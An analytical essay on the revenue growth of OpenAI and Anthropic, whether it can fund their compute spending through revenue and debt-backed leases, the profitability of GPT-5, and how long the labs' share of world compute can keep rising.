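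OpenAI's fourth-quarter accounts could make its plateau look milder than it is. A constant annualized run rate of $50 billion would produce $12.5 billion in quarterly revenue, 25% more than in the third quarter, because revenue was still rising during the summer. For the two companies' combined revenue to stay on a tripling pace, Anthropic would have to book about $23 billion, an increase of 35%. That would be slower than its third-quarter growth, so the combined trend could continue despite a flat quarter at OpenAI. If OpenAI remained flat into 2027, Anthropic would have to supply all the growth.

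OpenAI's reported plans still assume a rapid recovery. In late 2025, chief executive Sam Altman hinted that revenue could reach $100 billion by 2027 (Ma, 2025, *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s revenue is ‘well more’ than reports*). EconoTimes' *OpenAI Revenue Projection Reaches $105 Billion by 2027* (2026) gives a similar number but calls its figures unverified. If $105 billion means revenue booked during 2027, and the year starts at a run rate of $50 billion, the run rate would have to grow about 3.8× by year-end, to roughly $190 billion.

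### Can a trend predict anything without a cause?

One objection to this extrapolation is that a line through past revenue doesn't explain why revenue grew, and so gives no reason to expect more growth. Young companies' growth also usually slows, which strengthens the objection. You and Bye quote Exponential View as saying that growth at traditional software companies spikes and then levels off after one or two years of strong demand. They also write that a normal slowdown for the frontier labs would take growth from 3× a year to 2×, then to 50%, and then to the 20% to 30% of today's mature technology giants.

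Such slowdowns happen partly because each tripling requires adding three times as much revenue as the last. Tripling from $105 billion means adding $210 billion in annual revenue within twelve months, which is more than the whole generative AI market was worth in mid-2026, by Exponential View's estimate. Tripling again the following year would require another $630 billion.

The causes of growth can persist even if the forecaster never names them, so "predicts nothing" is too strong. Over the past two years, a simple extrapolation did better than most people who assumed a slowdown. You and Bye also propose causes, namely better models and wider adoption. But no one knows how much revenue a given improvement in capability brings in, so their explanation supports continued growth without supporting 3× in particular.

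The objection is more convincing when it comes to timing. In the simplest model of an S-curve, the logistic curve, revenue grows at the rate

*k* × (1 − *R*/*K*)

where *k* is the initial growth rate, *R* is current revenue and *K* is the ceiling. Suppose growth starts at 3× a year. When revenue reaches a tenth of the ceiling, growth is still 2.7× a year, a difference that could easily disappear among rounded and irregular press reports. At half the ceiling, it is down to 1.7×. A fitted exponential would look excellent for most of the climb and would give little warning before it failed. With repeated surges the problem is worse, because a lull between two surges looks the same as the approach to a final ceiling.

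The slowdown that You and Bye describe shows how much the timing matters. If combined revenue doubled in the year after August 2026, then grew 50% in the second year and 25% in the third, it would reach about $390 billion in August 2029. Three years of tripling would bring it to $2.8 trillion. The two paths would already differ by August 2027, when revenue would be $210 billion on the slower path and $315 billion with tripling.

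## Can revenue growth pay for continued growth in computing power?

Whether revenue doubles or triples by August 2027 also affects how fast AI improves, because the frontier labs need money to buy compute. You and Bye describe a feedback loop in which better models bring in more revenue, the revenue pays for more compute, and the labs use that compute to develop better models. Investors speed up the loop by lending or investing based on expected revenue, so a lab can get compute before its customers have paid for it.

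Friar, OpenAI's finance chief, calls the same loop a "flywheel" and writes that revenue "directly tracks available compute". She measures compute in gigawatts (GW) of electrical power capacity at the data centers OpenAI uses. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) converts her figures into H100-equivalents, each equal to the peak performance of one Nvidia H100 chip.

| End of year | Run rate | Power | H100-equivalents | Run rate per GW | Run rate per H100-equivalent |
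|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $2 billion | 0.2 GW | 103,000 | $10 billion | $19,400 |
| 2024 | $6 billion | 0.6 GW | 386,000 | $10 billion | $15,500 |
| 2025 | over $20 billion | 1.9 GW | 1.74 million | $10.5 billion | $11,500 |

OpenAI's revenue grew tenfold over the two years, and its power capacity grew 9.5-fold. This close match depends on measuring compute in gigawatts, because newer chips do more computation per watt. OpenAI's computing power grew about 17-fold, so its revenue per unit of computing power fell by about 40%.

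Even a perfect match between compute and revenue growth wouldn't show which causes the other. Any two series that triple every year will match, even if they are unrelated, and three year-end figures are too few to show which moved first. Compute can limit revenue, since a lab short of chips has to restrict usage. Friar firmly believes that more compute would have brought faster adoption, though a finance chief who needs to raise money for compute has a reason to say so. Revenue can also determine compute. Friar writes that OpenAI commits capital in stages, as it sees signs of real demand. In that case, compute would follow sales even if extra chips brought in no extra customers. Better models could also raise both by attracting customers and investors.

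Anthropic's accounts for 2026 help a little, because its revenue and its compute spending moved apart. Sacra gives compute and infrastructure expenses of $9.9 billion for the third quarter and $18.8 billion for the first nine months, along with ratios of revenue to compute that imply the rest of this table:

| Quarter of 2026 | Revenue | Compute and infrastructure | Revenue per dollar of compute |
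|---|---|---|---|
| First | $4.8 billion | $3.4 billion | $1.41 |
| Second | $11.6 billion | $5.6 billion | $2.08 |
| Third | $17.0 billion | $9.9 billion | $1.72 |

Revenue grew much faster than compute spending in the second quarter, and the reverse happened in the third. This suggests that demand rose first and Anthropic then hurried to buy enough compute to meet it. Earlier spending on compute still contributed to revenue, because Anthropic used that compute to develop the models its customers wanted.

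### What the labs spend on compute

Compute spending is growing 4× a year at Anthropic and 3× a year at OpenAI, according to a November 2026 finding in Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. Anthropic spent $433 million on compute in 2023 and was spending at an annual rate of nearly $40 billion by the third quarter of 2026.

Compute can grow faster than spending because chips have historically become about 30% more cost-effective each year, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). At that rate, 4× the money a year later would buy about 5× the compute. But the same analysis, by Josh You, reports that the price of renting AI chips rose about 30% in the first months of 2026, so some of the increase in the labs' spending went to higher prices.

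Anthropic can currently pay for its compute out of revenue. Its third-quarter revenue was 12 times that of a year earlier, while its compute spending in the first nine months was only 4.3 times that of the same months in 2025. It still made an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter, after a profit of $974 million in the second, according to the company filing reported in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). Anthropic mainly blamed short-term compute contracts, which cost significantly more than its multi-year deals. But without about $2 billion in non-cash charges for matching employees' donations, it would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion.

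The cash figures look even better, since Anthropic's operations brought in $6.6 billion more cash than they used in the first nine months of 2026. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the company still had $131 billion of the $141 billion it had raised. The money for Anthropic's compute this year has come more from customers than from investors.

OpenAI is in a weaker position. Its 2025 revenue was $13.07 billion against costs of $34 billion, according to press reports summarized in Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, and it reportedly spent $16 billion on cloud compute alone. It has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, when its revenue is on course to reach about $35 billion. It would then spend about $1.40 on compute for every dollar of revenue, up from about $1.20 in 2025. Investors and lenders have to cover the difference, along with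 salaries and all other costs.

### Anthropic's commitments

Anthropic's filing of November 2 disclosed about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for compute and infrastructure. EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) reports that an amendment eight days later raised the total to $900.9 billion, with payments running to 2045. Of this, $70.7 billion is due in the twelve months after September 30, 2026, slightly more than the $68 billion in revenue Anthropic would take in over a year at its third-quarter rate.

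How hard those commitments will be to meet depends on how fast revenue grows. If revenue starts at a rate of $68 billion a year and triples over the twelve months, Anthropic will book about $124 billion. That is $1.75 for each dollar of commitments, about the same as its third-quarter ratio of revenue to compute. If revenue grows by only half, Anthropic will book about $84 billion and have $13 billion left after those commitments for salaries, marketing and any compute it hasn't yet ordered. These estimates somewhat overstate the difficulty because they start from the third quarter's average rate, and revenue was rising, so it must have ended the quarter above that rate.

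The later years look less demanding. Anthropic expects to incur $451.6 billion of the total before the end of 2030. If that includes the first year's $70.7 billion, the rest averages about $117 billion a year, or 1.7 times its current revenue. If revenue tripled every year, it would pass that level within months. But Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, points out that Anthropic's customers can leave at any time, while its compute commitments are fixed. A long stall like OpenAI's in late 2026 would hurt Anthropic far more than slightly slower growth would.

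### Did GPT-5 pay for itself?

The heads of both companies have argued that each model earns back the cost of developing it, and that the companies lose money only because they are already paying for the next, more expensive one. If so, the loop could eventually run on revenue alone. Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho (2026), in *Can AI companies become profitable?*, tested this on GPT-5, which was OpenAI's flagship model from August 7 to December 11, 2025. OpenAI's finances aren't broken down by model, so they counted everything the company sold in those four months:

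| Item | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Revenue | $6 billion |
| Compute for running the models | $4 billion |
| Staff, excluding research and development | $1 billion |
| Sales and marketing | $0.5 billion |
| Legal, office and administrative costs | $0.2 billion |

Subtracting only the cost of compute leaves a gross profit of about $2 billion, or a gross margin of about 30% (90% interval 25% to 45%). Software companies typically have gross margins of 60% to 80%. Sevilla and colleagues lowered the margin from the study's January version in March, after new information raised their estimate of what the models cost to run. After the other costs in the table, OpenAI roughly broke even, not counting research and development or the roughly 20% of its revenue that it pays Microsoft.

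They then compared the gross profit with development costs. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development between the release of its previous major model, o3, on April 16 and the launch of GPT-5. That is two and a half times the $2 billion in gross profit it made after the launch. At a 30% margin, OpenAI would have needed about $17 billion in revenue to recover the $5 billion, nearly three times what it took in before it replaced GPT-5.

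Sevilla and colleagues admit that the choice of four months is somewhat arbitrary. Some of the work behind GPT-5 was older, and some of the spending will benefit later models. They also checked whether including its successor, GPT-5.2, would change the answer. By early March 2026, the models' combined gross profit was around $4 billion, against more than $7 billion in development costs, so they were still well short of breaking even.

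OpenAI's gross margin is low partly because it chose to serve free users, who accounted for an estimated 40% to 50% of its inference compute (the compute for running models). Leaving out that cost would roughly double the margin, to about 60%. OpenAI has begun to earn money from free users through advertising, which Sevilla and colleagues think could bring in $2 billion to $15 billion a year even with no new users.

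GPT-5 is evidence against the claim that models already pay for themselves, but it is only one case, from a company that was losing a lot of money. Anthropic's 2026 compute bill covers both developing models and serving customers, and its revenue has exceeded that bill in every quarter. So a lab can cover its development costs while growing quickly, at least during a surge in demand.

### Borrowing against future revenue

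When revenue isn't enough, a lab can get compute by promising to pay for it later. In November 2025, Anthropic announced a $50 billion plan for computing infrastructure in the United States, although its annualized revenue was below $9 billion. In Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (August 2026), Campbell Hutcheson traced nearly $50 billion of debt behind the plan. About $34.5 billion was for more than 1 GW of TPUs, Google's AI chips, and $15.2 billion for five data centers.

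Anthropic didn't borrow the money for the chips itself. Investors lend to a company set up for this one deal, which buys the chips and leases them to Anthropic for five years. Anthropic's lease payments cover the interest and repay the loans. If Anthropic stops paying, the lenders have a claim on the chips, and most of them are also protected by Broadcom, which supplies the TPU systems and profits when more of them are sold. The debt has three parts:

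| Part | Amount | Interest rate | Backed by Broadcom |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | $6 billion | 1 percentage point above US Treasury bonds | Yes |
| A2 | $24 billion | 5.75% | Yes |
| B | $4.5 billion | 8.5% | No |

The difference of 2.75 percentage points between A2 and B comes to $660 million a year on $24 billion of debt. Part of that difference exists because A2 investors are repaid before B investors, so Hutcheson treats it as an upper limit on the value of Broadcom's promise.

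Financing for the data centers works similarly. The cloud company Fluidstack rents them from the developers and supplies the capacity to Anthropic, and Google covers part of the lenders' losses if Fluidstack stops paying. The debt at one site, Lake Mariner, still carries 7.75% interest, perhaps because investors also worry about construction delays.

Hutcheson concludes that finance is unlikely to be the immediate limit on growth in computing power. Lenders committed much of this money before Anthropic's revenue surged, so they should be willing to lend more now. That seems right for the near term, but only 13% of the chip debt lacked Broadcom's backing, so the deal is better evidence of lenders' trust in Broadcom than in Anthropic. Broadcom and its financial partners want to support more than 20 GW of such deployments through 2028. On the same terms, 20 GW could require Broadcom to back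 as much as $600 billion of debt.

Arrangements like these put much of the spending on other companies' books. Anthropic spent only $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026, but by the end of June it had signed $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet started, according to Global Data Center Hub (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion*. The owners of the chips and buildings can finance them because Anthropic has promised to pay.

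Those owners are also running short of spare cash. The largest cloud companies' capital expenditure (capex), mainly on chips and data centers, reached $156.1 billion in the first quarter of 2026. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) projects $770 billion for the year and over $1 trillion for 2027. A June finding listed in Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* projected that the combined capex of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed their cash from operations in the third quarter of 2026. After that, they would have to draw on savings, borrow or sell shares to keep building at the same pace.

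The Bank of England has warned in general terms since late 2025 that debt-financed AI investment could threaten financial stability. Losses could spread through Broadcom's deal, for example, because Broadcom guarantees the debt that pays for its own products. If Anthropic failed to pay, Broadcom could both lose a major customer and have to cover lenders' losses.

Hutcheson and the Bank can both be right. Lenders may be willing to finance the next few years of growth, and doing so may make an eventual slowdown worse. Debt is cheapest while revenue is growing quickly, but it becomes expensive or unavailable when growth stops and the labs would need it most.

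### How much of the world's compute is left?

So far the frontier labs have been able to expand their computing power faster than the AI industry as a whole, because others were using most of the world's AI compute. At the end of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic together used about 2.9 million H100-equivalents by Epoch AI's central estimates, or 18% of the roughly 16 million that were probably in operation. The five largest frontier developers, which also include the labs at Google, Meta and SpaceX, used about 38%.

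Josh You's May 2026 analysis asks how long this can last. Suppose that OpenAI and Anthropic together have 20% of the world's compute, and that theirs grows 4× a year while the world's grows 3×. Their share after *t* years is

0.2 × (4/3)ᵗ

The labs' share of total compute doubles after ln 2 / ln(4/3) ≈ 2.4 years and reaches 80% after 4.8 years. These times depend heavily on both growth rates. Epoch AI has since estimated that the compute added worldwide each quarter has grown about 2.5× a year since 2024. If total compute grows at that rate too, the share doubles in a year and a half and reaches 80% in just under three years.

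The labs' growth may also slow. OpenAI expects its data centers to reach "low double-digit" gigawatts in 2027. If that means 12 GW by the end of the year, its power capacity will grow 2.5× a year, and its computing power perhaps 3.3×, assuming that chips keep improving as they did in 2024 and 2025. With the world's computing power growing 2.5× a year, this gives almost the same timetable as You's original example.

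Once the labs use nearly all of the world's compute, their compute can grow only as fast as the total. To keep growing 4× a year, the industry would have to add about four times as much compute each year as the year before. Better chips would provide part of the increase, and higher capex the rest. If chips improve at the historical rate of 30% a year, capex would have to grow 4/1.3 ≈ 3.1× a year. Compute per dollar rose faster in 2025, when newly installed compute grew 2.7× while the cloud companies' capex grew only about 70%. Even if that happened every year, capex would still have to grow about 2.5× annually. You's conclusion is that capex would have to more than double each year.

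He starts from perhaps $1 trillion of AI capex in 2027. The table compares growth of 2.5× a year from that level with the two labs' combined run rate if it triples every year from $105 billion in August 2026:

| Year | Capex needed | Labs' run rate in August |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | $1 trillion | $0.3 trillion |
| 2028 | $2.5 trillion | $0.9 trillion |
| 2029 | $6.3 trillion | $2.8 trillion |

The labs can pay for each year's capex over time, because chips last for several years and the labs mostly rent them. Even so, revenue that tripled every year would be less than half of annual capex in 2029, and that capex would equal about 6% of today's world economy. You thinks such growth would be feasible only if AI started to accelerate economic growth dramatically. Otherwise, he expects the labs' compute growth to slow within a few years.

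He doesn't expect progress to hit a "wall" when that happens. With flat capex, companies still buy new chips every year, and each year's chips are better. Suppose the world's compute has just tripled in a year, capex then stays constant, and chips improve by 30% a year. If no chips are retired, total compute grows by a factor of 1.9 in the first year, 1.6 in the second and 1.5 in the third. Labs can also develop new models with a fixed amount of compute.

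More efficient use of chips would also help keep revenue growing. In November 2026, Epoch AI found that the world's capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6× in a year, while the underlying computing capacity had grown 2.6×. If gains like that continue, the labs could serve far more customers even after their compute growth slows, though competition might force them to pass on much of the saving through lower prices. Nolan reports that price cuts and contractual discounts already reduced Anthropic's revenue growth between the second and third quarters by about $600 million.
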